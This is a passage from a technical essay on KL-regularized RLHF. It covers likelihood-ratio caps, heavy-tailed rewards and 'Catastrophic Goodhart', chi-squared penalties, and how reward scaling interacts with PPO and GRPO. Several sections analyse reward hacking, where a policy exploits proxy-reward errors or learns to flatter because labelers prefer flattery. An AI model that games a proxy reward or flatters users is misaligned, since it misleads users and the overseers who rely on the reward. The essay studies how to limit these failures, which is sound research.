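π*(y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5/β)).

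If the first response wins only 80% of the time, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.3. The table shows that response's optimal probability under both kinds of reward.

| β | Win probability, 80% wins | Win probability, 100% wins | Bradley–Terry, 80% wins | Bradley–Terry, 100% wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.535 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.999999 | 1 |

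If a response with a true win rate of 80% happens to win every sampled comparison, its probability under the policy at β = 1 rises from 0.574 to 0.622 with the bounded reward. With the Bradley–Terry reward, it rises from 0.8 to 1, so the policy never produces the other response.

To train on this objective without a reward model, Azar and colleagues derived a loss called identity preference optimization (IPO). For each comparison, it pulls the log-odds of winner against loser towards the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/(2β), and it penalizes overshooting as well as falling short. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this controls the ratio between two compared responses, not how far either has moved from the reference policy. The objection is sound, as an example in Azar and colleagues' appendix shows. It has three responses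 but comparisons between only two of them, so a policy can minimize the loss whatever probability it gives the third. The cap therefore need not hold for a policy trained this way on incomplete data.

### Heavy and light tails

Even if no response always wins, a reward model may be able to output arbitrarily high scores. What matters then is how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, under which a reward is heavy-tailed if

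exp(s·t)·P_ref(r > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every s > 0.

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws such as 1/t³ are heavy-tailed, as is the lognormal distribution. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for π* no longer defines a policy. Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can exploit this:

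1. Choose a gain a and a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to a/t. Scale all of them up by the same factor, and scale the other responses down to compensate.
3. Work out the reward. A probability of nearly a/t has moved to responses worth more than t, so the average reward rises by about a or more.
4. Work out the KL divergence. It is roughly (a/t)·log(1/P_ref(r > t)), or a little less.
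5. Increase t. If the tail is heavy, log(1/P_ref(r > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero while the gain remains.

The next table gives the KL divergence for a = 10 when P_ref(r > t) is 1/t³, when P_ref(r > t) is exp(−t), and when the reward is standard normal.

| t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
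| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

The average reward rises by about 10 in the exponential and normal cases and by about 15 in the power-law case, because power-law scores above t average 1.5t. Since a can be any number, the objective has no maximum at any β in the power-law case. The exponential case is on the boundary. Raising the average reward by 10 adds about 10 units of KL, so the change improves the objective whenever β is below 1, and Z is finite only when β is above 1.

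### What happens to quality?

The power-law policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time, but one answer in ten thousand gets an enormous score. If that score is an error, the reward has gone up by 15 without benefiting users. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

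"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. Its theorem on language models requires a heavy-tailed proxy with a finite mean and a reward that depends only on the finished text. Under these conditions, some policies have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy and an arbitrarily large average proxy reward. If utility itself is light-tailed, its average can't rise above the reference policy's in the limit as the KL divergence goes to zero. These results don't require the error to be independent of utility.

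These results show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case utility could grow too.

Light tails give a guarantee only with an added assumption, here that the error is independent of utility. If both are also light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. (The tails must be lighter than exponential for the optimum to exist at every β.) Independence matters because it makes the error's factor in the weights cancel, so the optimal policy has exactly the distribution of utility it would have had without any error.

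Real errors are unlikely to be independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility and has light tails, but large errors occur only on responses of middling utility. Selecting for very high proxy scores then returns middling responses. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall during optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

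### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues' evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might suggest a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

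A sample of 16,000 texts can't reveal much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, which are the ones that matter here. So the researchers also searched adversarially for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.6 above the reference average, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas the construction needs a large gain in reward at a small divergence.

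I read this as decent evidence about these two models and weak evidence about others. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also say that stronger searches might find heavy tails in open models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

### What a bound prevents

The construction depends on arbitrarily high rewards, which a bound rules out. If the power-law reward is clipped at 100, the policy that moved a probability of 0.0001 onto the extreme responses gains about 0.01 instead of 15. With a bounded reward, the gain is at most R·√(KL/2), so any policy with almost no KL divergence has almost no gain.

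A reward bounded between 0 and 1 can still be wrong. If labelers always prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, the two-response calculation above applies unchanged, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy flatters 99.3% of the time. The bound keeps β effective, so a developer can at least reduce the damage by raising β.

Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. If its developer clips the reward, the agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. However, researchers routinely clip changes in score to the range from −1 to 1 when they train agents on Atari games.

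### Isn't every reward bounded anyway?

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so it has finitely many possible responses. Any reward that gives each of them a finite score therefore has a highest and a lowest value and, strictly speaking, is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues concede this in a footnote and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

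The objection is correct but doesn't help much. Suppose rewards range over 20 points and β is 0.1. The cap is then exp(200), about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is too large to matter in practice. Similarly, a power-law reward that stops at a million is bounded, but every row of the table above still applies to it. A bound is useful only when R/β is small enough.

The objection fails outright when every comparison favors the same response. With only two responses, any particular reward is bounded, but the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite reward fits best and the cap has no reward to apply to. The size of the gap depends on when training stops.

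### Sub-Gaussian rewards

Mroueh replaces the bound with a condition on the tails. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

log E_ref[exp(s·(r − r̄))] ≤ s²σ²/2 for every s,

where r̄ is again the reference policy's average reward. Roughly, extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting s = 1/β shows that Z is finite for every β. The average reward of any policy then exceeds r̄ by at most σ·√(2·KL). A reward with range R always satisfies the condition with σ = R/2, which gives R·√(KL/2) again.

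So a sub-Gaussian reward limits the average gain as a bounded one does. It does not restore the likelihood-ratio cap, because a response with a high enough score can still become more likely by any factor. Such responses are very rare under the reference policy, though, and this gives some protection. When the reward has a normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts that distribution up by σ²/β and leaves its width alone. Consider a behavior that occurs once in a million responses and, in the worst case, coincides with the highest-scoring millionth:

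| σ/β | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 60% |

The ratio σ/β replaces the R/β used for bounded rewards, and it can be much smaller. For example, a reward model might have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary responses but a range of 20 over all possible responses. However, σ depends on the far tail of the reward distribution, which nobody can sample.

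Mroueh also considers sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between normal and exponential. The limit on the gain becomes σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures the extra weight in the tail, and the condition guarantees a finite Z only if β is greater than c. He presents fatter tails as a way past the square-root limit, since a better algorithm cannot exceed it. With a proxy reward, however, the additional reward may consist of errors.

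### Penalizing the chi-squared divergence

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can change the penalty. Consider the objective

E[r] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_ref).

For small changes in the policy, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so the factor of 1/2 makes this penalty agree with β·KL near the reference policy. Write w for the likelihood ratio. The objective equals the reference policy's average of w·r − (β/2)·(w² − 1), and w must average 1. Setting the derivative equal to a constant c gives

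w(y) = (r(y) − c)/β, or 0 if this is negative.

Since w is never below (r − c)/β, averaging gives 1 ≥ (r̄ − c)/β, so c is at least r̄ − β. Therefore

w(y) ≤ 1 + (r_max − r̄)/β ≤ 1 + R/β.

The limit grows linearly in R/β, where the KL penalty gives an exponential. At R/β = 10 it is 11 instead of 22,026, and at R/β = 200 it is 201. In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 2 and 8 and β = 1, the optimal policies are very different:

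| Response | Reference probability | Optimal, KL penalty | Optimal, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.066 | 0.679 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.913 | 0.083 |

The chi-squared penalty also limits the gain in reward for most heavy tails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can gain more than √(Var_ref(r)·χ²), so the gain is limited whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. The power-law policy with t = 100,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.0024 but a chi-squared divergence of about ten million. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, such as 1/t^1.5, the gain can still grow without limit.

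Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend this penalty but define a reasonable proxy differently. They require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated on the reference policy's behavior. They reject the assumption that the error is small everywhere, because in realistic cases of reward hacking they found proxies that were wildly wrong in some situations. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

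With the chi-squared penalty, a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy guarantees that the average true reward improves, as long as no response drops to probability zero. In that case, w − 1 equals (r − r̄)/β, so the change in the average true reward is exactly the covariance of the two rewards under the reference policy, divided by β. Suppose that C has a proxy reward of 8 but a true reward of −8, while the proxy rewards of A and B are correct. The correlation is only 0.13. At β = 1, optimizing the proxy with the chi-squared penalty raises the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.69, while optimizing it with the KL penalty lowers the average to −7.17.

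That comparison is a little unfair because the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strict once the policy has moved far. But tuning β barely helps the KL penalty here. It needs a β of about 13 before there is any improvement, and the best it can reach is 0.504. The chi-squared penalty reaches 0.79 at β = 0.66, where A disappears, but it isn't safe at every setting either. At β = 0.1, the true reward falls to −4.13.

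Laidlaw and colleagues compared the chi-squared and KL penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. They report that the chi-squared penalty was usually less sensitive to its coefficient and often produced a higher true reward. Their preferred version compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there. In their experiments, estimating this divergence required training an additional network.

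Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at the same χ² penalty by asking how much preference data a learner needs. χ² is larger for policies that the data cover badly, so the penalty discourages those policies. Their algorithm is a one-line change to DPO. They prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and a bounded reward, it competes with any policy the data cover well. They also prove that no algorithm can have this guarantee for general preferences, which need not come from a reward.

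Their algorithm combines the chi-squared and KL penalties, for good reason. The chi-squared penalty alone can remove a response completely, as happened to A, and a policy that gives a response probability zero no longer carries information about that response's reward. Adding β·KL to the objective changes the condition for the optimum to w + log w = (r − c)/β, with a different constant c. Now w is always positive. Its smallest value is at most 1 because w averages 1, and it follows that

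exp(−R/β) ≤ w(y) ≤ 1 + R/β.

The combined penalty thus keeps the KL penalty's lower limit and the chi-squared penalty's much stricter upper one.

A strict upper limit on the likelihood ratio is a disadvantage when the reward is right. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a reliable checker awards 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Reaching a success rate of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 5,000. A β of 0.109 achieves this under the KL penalty, but the chi-squared penalty requires a β of at most 0.0002.

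## Is rescaling the reward the same as changing the KL coefficient?

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by c. This equivalence holds for the objective, but training code may not preserve it. For example, GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, usually discards the scale of the reward.

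### The proof

With reward c·r and coefficient β, the objective is

E[c·r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = c·( E[r] − (β/c)·KL(π‖π_ref) ).

The expression in the outer brackets is the objective with reward r and coefficient β/c. The equation holds for every policy and c is positive, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order and have the same maximizer. A neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly, but the best policy it can represent is the same under both objectives.

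If the rewards in the three-response example double to 0, 4 and 16 and β rises from 1 to 2, the rewards divided by β are still 0, 2 and 8, so the optimal policy still gives C with probability 0.913. Only the maximum value of the objective changes, from 3.49 to 6.97. If the rewards double but β stays at 1, C's probability rises to 0.9998 and the cap rises from 2,981 to about 8.9 million.

The rule also works on a finished policy. Raising the likelihood ratio to a power λ multiplies r/β by λ, so the optimal policy at β/λ follows from the one at β:

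π*_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ.

With λ = 2, this formula turns C's 0.913 into 0.9998 without using the rewards. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses Liu and colleagues' token-by-token approximation of the formula to estimate the policy at a nearby β without training another model. The method then chooses a β for each comparison in the training data.

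### Comparing coefficients between papers

A KL coefficient means little without the scale of the reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, human ratings were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward was a negative mean squared error with a large magnitude. Even at 500, the model improved on its main measure. You can't tell from these numbers alone which project penalized drift more heavily. The units of the reward matter too. An error in squared milliseconds is a million times the same error in squared seconds, so a change of units could turn a coefficient of 500 into 0.0005 without affecting the policy.

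A Bradley–Terry reward model has a natural unit, because a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time. The labels therefore set the scale. Suppose one group of labelers picks the better of two responses 73% of the time and a more careful group picks it 88% of the time. The fitted gaps are 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, optimization multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by 7.4 with the first group's labels and by 55 with the second's, although the responses are the same. If the labels are unanimous, the gap also depends on when training stops, as the previous section showed.

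The reward's scale measures how consistently people notice a difference, not how much the difference matters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization models mostly copied whole sentences, and they suspected that labelers used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Features that are easy to check produce consistent labels, which lead to large reward gaps. The choice of examples also affects the scale. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on Chinese comparisons and another on English ones. The Chinese model was more accurate, which they attribute to clearer differences between the paired responses. Clearer differences also produce larger reward gaps, so a KL coefficient tuned for one of these models probably wouldn't suit the other.

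Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, so the labels no longer influenced the reward's overall scale. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, and without normalization each new model could have changed how strongly a given β constrained the policy. They used fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for the two summarization tasks, so the reward's standard deviation was 10 times β in one and about 33 times β in the other. These ratios somewhat overstate the pressure on the policy, because the normalization pooled all prompts and variance between prompts doesn't move the policy.

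Rescaling leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if every term in the objective is multiplied by the same factor. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to continuations without a period in the right place. If the reward model's scores and β both doubled while that score stayed at −1, the formatting rule would carry half its former weight relative to the other terms. The InstructGPT runs also mixed pretraining data into the optimization, and the weight on such a term would have to be scaled too.

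### What changes under a KL budget?

Instead of setting a price for KL divergence, a developer can set a limit on it. Mroueh writes this as maximizing E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ, where Δ is the budget and the divergence is an average over prompts. The solution has the same form as π*, with a multiplier λ in place of β, and λ takes whatever value makes the divergence equal to Δ. (If even the highest-reward policy costs less than Δ, the limit has no effect.)

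The constraint doesn't involve the reward. Multiplying all rewards by c therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and λ becomes c·λ. In the three-response example, a budget of 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural) corresponds to λ = 1.84:

| Rule | Rewards 0, 2, 8 | Rewards 0, 4, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β = 1.84 | C at 33%, KL of 1.0 | C at 95%, KL of 4.2 |
| KL budget of 1 | C at 33%, λ = 1.84 | C at 33%, λ = 3.67 |

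A KL budget protects against accidental changes in reward scale, but it also cancels deliberate ones. A developer who distrusts a reward model might divide its scores by ten to limit drift. With a fixed β, this lowers the cap from exp(R/β) to exp(R/(10β)). With a budget, λ also falls by a factor of ten, so the policy drifts as far as before. Clipping the reward still affects the policy under a budget because it changes the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

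A KL budget also gives weak protection against rare behaviors. If the reference policy shows a behavior once in a million responses and the reward favors it even slightly over everything else, the highest-reward policy within the budget uses the entire budget on that behavior. A budget of one nat raises the behavior's probability to 9.5%, and 10 nats raise it to 76%. Under a fixed β, a tiny reward gap would barely change that probability.

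### Adaptive KL controllers

Ziegler and colleagues observed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Clipping limits the change in β to 2% per update, so compensating for a doubled reward takes at least 35 updates, and compensating for a hundredfold increase takes at least 233. The runs had about 1,950 batches, so with one update per batch there was time to compensate for either.

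An adaptive controller approximates a KL budget, but it reacts with a delay and relies on a noisy estimate of the divergence. It also lowers β when the policy has drifted less than the target, whereas a budget only sets an upper limit. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the divergence is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the reward barely distinguishes between responses, a fixed β keeps the policy near the reference, but the controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves. The final β then depends on the training run, so the cap exp(R/β) is not known in advance.

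*Pixelis* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, uses a more elaborate controller that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in the error. Its target is 0.15 nats per token, which adds up to 75 nats over 500 tokens, whereas the targets of 6 and 10 nats were for continuations of 24 tokens. The controller also keeps β between 0.001 and 100. If the reward's scale would require a value outside that range, β stops at the limit and the scale again affects how far the policy drifts.

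### Gradient descent and Adam

Multiplying both the reward and β by c leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can change the training run. The gradient becomes c times as large, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c. With c = 100, the run could diverge.

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*. It keeps a moving average m of each gradient component and a moving average v of its square, and the step is proportional to

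m / (√v + ε).

If the gradient grows by a factor c, both m and √v grow by c, and the factor cancels in their ratio when ε is zero. The recommended ε is 10⁻⁸, which matters only for very small gradients. A component of size 10⁻⁸ gets half the normal step, and multiplying it by 100 brings the step to 99% of normal. But in a model with 7 billion parameters and a gradient norm of 1, a typical component is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times larger than ε.

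Adam cancels a scaling factor only if it multiplies the whole gradient. If the reward doubles while β stays the same, only the reward's part of the gradient doubles. This changes the direction of the update, and the policy moves toward the optimum for a smaller effective KL coefficient.

The scaling factor must also stay constant for Adam to cancel it, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) states. With Kingma and Ba's recommended settings, Adam's running average of the gradient, m, adapts over about ten steps, while its running average of the squared gradient, v, takes about a thousand. If an otherwise constant gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, m adjusts much sooner than √v, and after 17 steps the updates are about five times their normal size. Changing the reward model mid-run could cause such a jump, which is another reason to normalize each new model's rewards.

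### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, and it became the standard choice for RLHF. A typical version works like this:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The program subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward.
3. A second network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come at each token. The advantage is the amount by which the outcome beats the prediction.
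4. The program normalizes the advantages by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation.
5. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It gives no credit for moving a token's probability beyond a set percentage of its value when the batch was sampled.

Rescaling the reward is still equivalent to changing the KL coefficient here because the penalty is subtracted from the reward before the normalization. Multiplying the reward by c gives c·r − β·log(π/π_ref), which is c times the penalized reward with coefficient β/c. If the critic's predictions also scale by c, so do the advantages, and the division in step 4 removes c. A run with reward c·r and coefficient β then makes the same updates as a run with reward r and coefficient β/c, whichever optimizer they use.

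*REINFORCE++* (2025) comes closest to this ideal. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and normalizes over the whole batch, but it has no critic. Its advantages depend on c only because of a small constant in the denominator. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes an open-source training framework whose PPO features include advantage normalization with global statistics. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the PPO implementation in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library, also normalizes advantages.

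The effect of rescaling the reward depends mainly on whether the code divides by a standard deviation before or after it subtracts the KL penalty. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes both practices. Some programs normalize the reward model's raw score, using a mean and standard deviation estimated before PPO begins. This removes the factor c before the penalty is subtracted, so rescaling the raw reward has no effect, and β is in effect a number of standard deviations. Other programs "whiten" the step-level rewards, dividing all of them in a batch by their standard deviation. If these rewards already include the penalty, the division leaves the ratio between reward and penalty unchanged.

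Small implementation details can break the exact equivalence. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the whitening function from Ziegler and colleagues' code. The function subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and, when whitening rewards, adds the original mean back. Doubling the penalized rewards doubles this mean but leaves the rest of the whitened reward unchanged, so every token's reward shifts by the same constant. This shouldn't matter when all responses have the same length, but otherwise it slightly encourages or discourages long ones.

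Rescaling the reward causes more trouble when there is a learned critic. Both OpenRLHF and Zheng and colleagues start the critic from the reward model's weights, so its first predictions are on the reward model's scale. If a developer then multiplies the scores by ten, those predictions are about ten times too small. Adam moves the critic's weights at roughly the same speed whatever the size of the error, so the critic takes longer to become accurate when the scale factor c is larger. Until then, the advantages contain errors that don't scale with c. These errors add noise to the updates, and also bias them in versions that use the critic to estimate future rewards. OpenRLHF freezes the policy at the start of training to give the critic time to learn, which should reduce the problem.

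Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, can also interfere. If the program doesn't normalize advantages, a larger c pushes the gradient norms of more batches over the threshold, and batches with large gradients lose influence relative to the others. Zheng and colleagues consider gradient clipping one of the less critical details of PPO.

They also tested reward scaling by dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, and found similar training trajectories with and without it. This is weak evidence for the equivalence because they treat the KL penalty as a separate modification, so the comparison seems to have had no penalty to weigh against the reward.

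### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) and *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) both give the usual version of GRPO, which subtracts β times the KL penalty after dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of eight responses is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct response then has an advantage of 2.65, and the others have −0.38. If the correct response earns 1,000 instead, the advantages and the penalty stay the same. Rescaling the reward therefore has no effect, and only changing β shifts the trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty.

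Vojnovic and Yun derived a formula for the resulting policy when a question has two possible answers. They assume large groups, ignore PPO-style clipping, and look for a policy that further training would leave unchanged. The next table applies their formula, with β = 1, to an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and compares the result with the exact optimum π*.

| Reward gap in favor of the answer | Probability under π* | Probability under GRPO |
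|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 51% |

At β = 0.04, which was then the default in TRL, GRPO raises the probability of the better answer to at least 99.8%, even if the two answers' scores differ by only 0.0001, provided the reference policy gives that answer nonzero probability. For that reward range, the likelihood-ratio cap would be exp(0.0025), which allows an increase of only 0.25%, so the cap based on the raw reward range R doesn't apply to GRPO. A reward model that scores the responses almost identically still produces full-sized advantages, and some of them may reflect only noise.

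GRPO's advantages cannot exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, where G is the group size. For a group of eight, this bound is 2.65. GRPO's standard penalty has the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Vojnovic and Yun show that if GRPO used the ordinary KL penalty instead, the resulting policy would be π_ref·exp(A/β)/Z, where A is a response's average advantage. The cap would then hold with a range of at most 2√(G − 1). For G = 8 and β = 0.04, the cap would be exp(132), which is far too large to be useful.

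Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ can be described as using an effective KL coefficient of β·σ, which differs from prompt to prompt. Without the division, the reward's scale matters again. For a group of size G, the reward term then equals (1 − 1/G) times the average reward, up to a constant, so a group of eight has an effective coefficient of about 1.14·β.

Some GRPO code puts the penalty inside the reward. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), for example, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then standardizes the result within each group. As in PPO, this scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so multiplying the reward by c has the effect of dividing β by c. Anyone who copies a KL coefficient from one GRPO project to another therefore needs to know whether each project puts the penalty inside the reward.

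Even when the overall scale of the reward has no effect, the relative scales of the rewards being combined still matter. Wang and Xiong add a learned reward to the fraction of written rules that a response satisfies. They multiply that fraction by 10 and subtract 7.5 to match the magnitude of the learned reward. The subtraction has no effect on the policy, but the factor of 10 makes each rule count ten times as much. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no criteria with continuous scores, and handles the same problem by standardizing each reward before adding them up. It measures the statistics for this once, on the fine-tuned model before GRPO starts, and then keeps them fixed.

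## When does a reward transform act like a different penalty for each prompt?

A reward transform replaces the reward with some function of it before training. If the function only stretches and shifts each prompt's rewards, it has exactly the same effect as using a different KL coefficient for each prompt. For curved functions such as the sigmoid, the effect is only approximately the same, and the approximation is good only when the responses to a prompt have similar rewards.

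### Stretching and shifting

Suppose a developer replaces r(x, y) with a(x)·r(x, y) + b(x), where a(x) is positive. Both numbers may differ between prompts, but all responses to one prompt share them. The shift b(x) cancels, so the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(a(x)·r(x, y)/β).

Multiplying the rewards for a prompt x by a positive factor a(x) gives the same optimal policy as keeping the raw reward and using a KL coefficient of β/a(x), called the effective KL coefficient. A developer who trusts a reward model on programming questions but not on medical ones could multiply the medical rewards by 0.2. This makes the effective penalty on those prompts five times as strong and lowers their cap from exp(R/β) to exp(R/(5β)).

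The equivalence is slightly weaker than for uniform rescaling. The factor that comes out of the objective, a(x), now differs between prompts, so it weights them. The exact optimum doesn't depend on these weights, because each prompt is optimized separately. But a neural network shares its parameters among all prompts, so when improving the objective on one prompt worsens it on another, training favors the prompts with a larger a(x).

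### Curved transforms

Let u be any increasing function of the reward, and take two responses with rewards r₀ < r₁. Optimizing u(r) multiplies the odds of the better response by exp([u(r₁) − u(r₀)]/β). The raw reward gives the same result with the coefficient

β_eff = β·(r₁ − r₀) / (u(r₁) − u(r₀)).

When the two rewards are close, the effective penalty is approximately β/u′(r), where u′ is the slope of u. The penalty is therefore weaker where the transform is steeper.

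With three or more different rewards, each pair may need a different coefficient. In the three-response example with β = 1, clipping the rewards at 3 leaves the gap between A and B at 2, so the effective coefficient for that pair is still 1. The gap between B and C shrinks from 6 to 1, so their effective coefficient is 6. For A and C, it is 2.67. Under the optimal policy for the clipped rewards, B has probability 0.70. With the raw rewards, no KL coefficient raises B's probability above 0.41, because a coefficient low enough to make B much more likely than A raises C's probability even more.

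A single coefficient per prompt therefore exists only if u is a straight line on the rewards that occur for that prompt. This is always true when the prompt has only two distinct rewards, as with a checker that awards 0 or 1. When u is not a straight line on those rewards, a prompt-dependent penalty only approximates the transform's effect, and the approximation requires the prompt's rewards to lie in a narrow band.

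### The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), is the function that turns a reward gap into a win probability in the Bradley–Terry model. As a transform, it takes the centered reward z = r − r_ref(x), where r_ref(x) is a reference value for the prompt. The log-sigmoid is its logarithm. Their slopes give these effective coefficients:

- sigmoid: β·(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z));
- log-sigmoid: β·(1 + exp(z)).

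| Centered reward | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 57β | 1.02β |
| 0 | 4β | 2β |
| 4 | 57β | 56β |

Suppose a model already answers a prompt well, with two responses scoring 4 and 5, and β is 0.1. The raw reward multiplies the odds of the better response by 22,026, while the sigmoid and log-sigmoid each multiply them by only 1.12. If the responses score −5 and −4 instead, the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds by about 19,600, nearly as much as the raw reward, but the sigmoid still multiplies them by only 1.12. The sigmoid therefore limits drift on prompts with good answers but also leaves bad answers almost unchanged, while the log-sigmoid concentrates the optimization on prompts with bad answers.

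Centering is essential because Bradley–Terry data don't determine the level of the rewards. Adding 4 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy for the raw reward, but without centering it could raise the log-sigmoid's effective coefficient from 2β to 56β.

The sigmoid has a range of at most 1, so its cap is exp(1/β). The log-sigmoid never exceeds 0 but has no minimum, so only upward drift has a limit. Suppose the reference policy scores at or above r_ref(x) with probability q. Those responses have a transformed reward of at least log(1/2), so the earlier limit for rewards without a minimum becomes

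π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 2^(1/β)/q.

With the reference value at the 85th percentile, q is 0.15, and a response can become at most about 13 times more likely at β = 1 and about 6,800 times more likely at β = 0.1. If the model hardly ever reaches the reference value, q is tiny and the limit is too high to be useful. A response 20 points below the reference value becomes at least 36 million times less likely at β = 1. This is fine if the response is terrible, but the transform doesn't protect a good response that the reward model scores far too low.

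### Why the log-sigmoid?

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a goal instead of choosing it for its shape. They want the model to sample from the reference policy's responses given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x, y). To control the strength of the adjustment, they raise the probability to a power:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x, y)^(1/β).

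The optimal policy for a transformed reward u is proportional to π_ref·exp(u/β). The two match if u = log P(good|x, y).

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would win a comparison against a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model gives this event the probability sigmoid(r − r_ref), and the transform follows:

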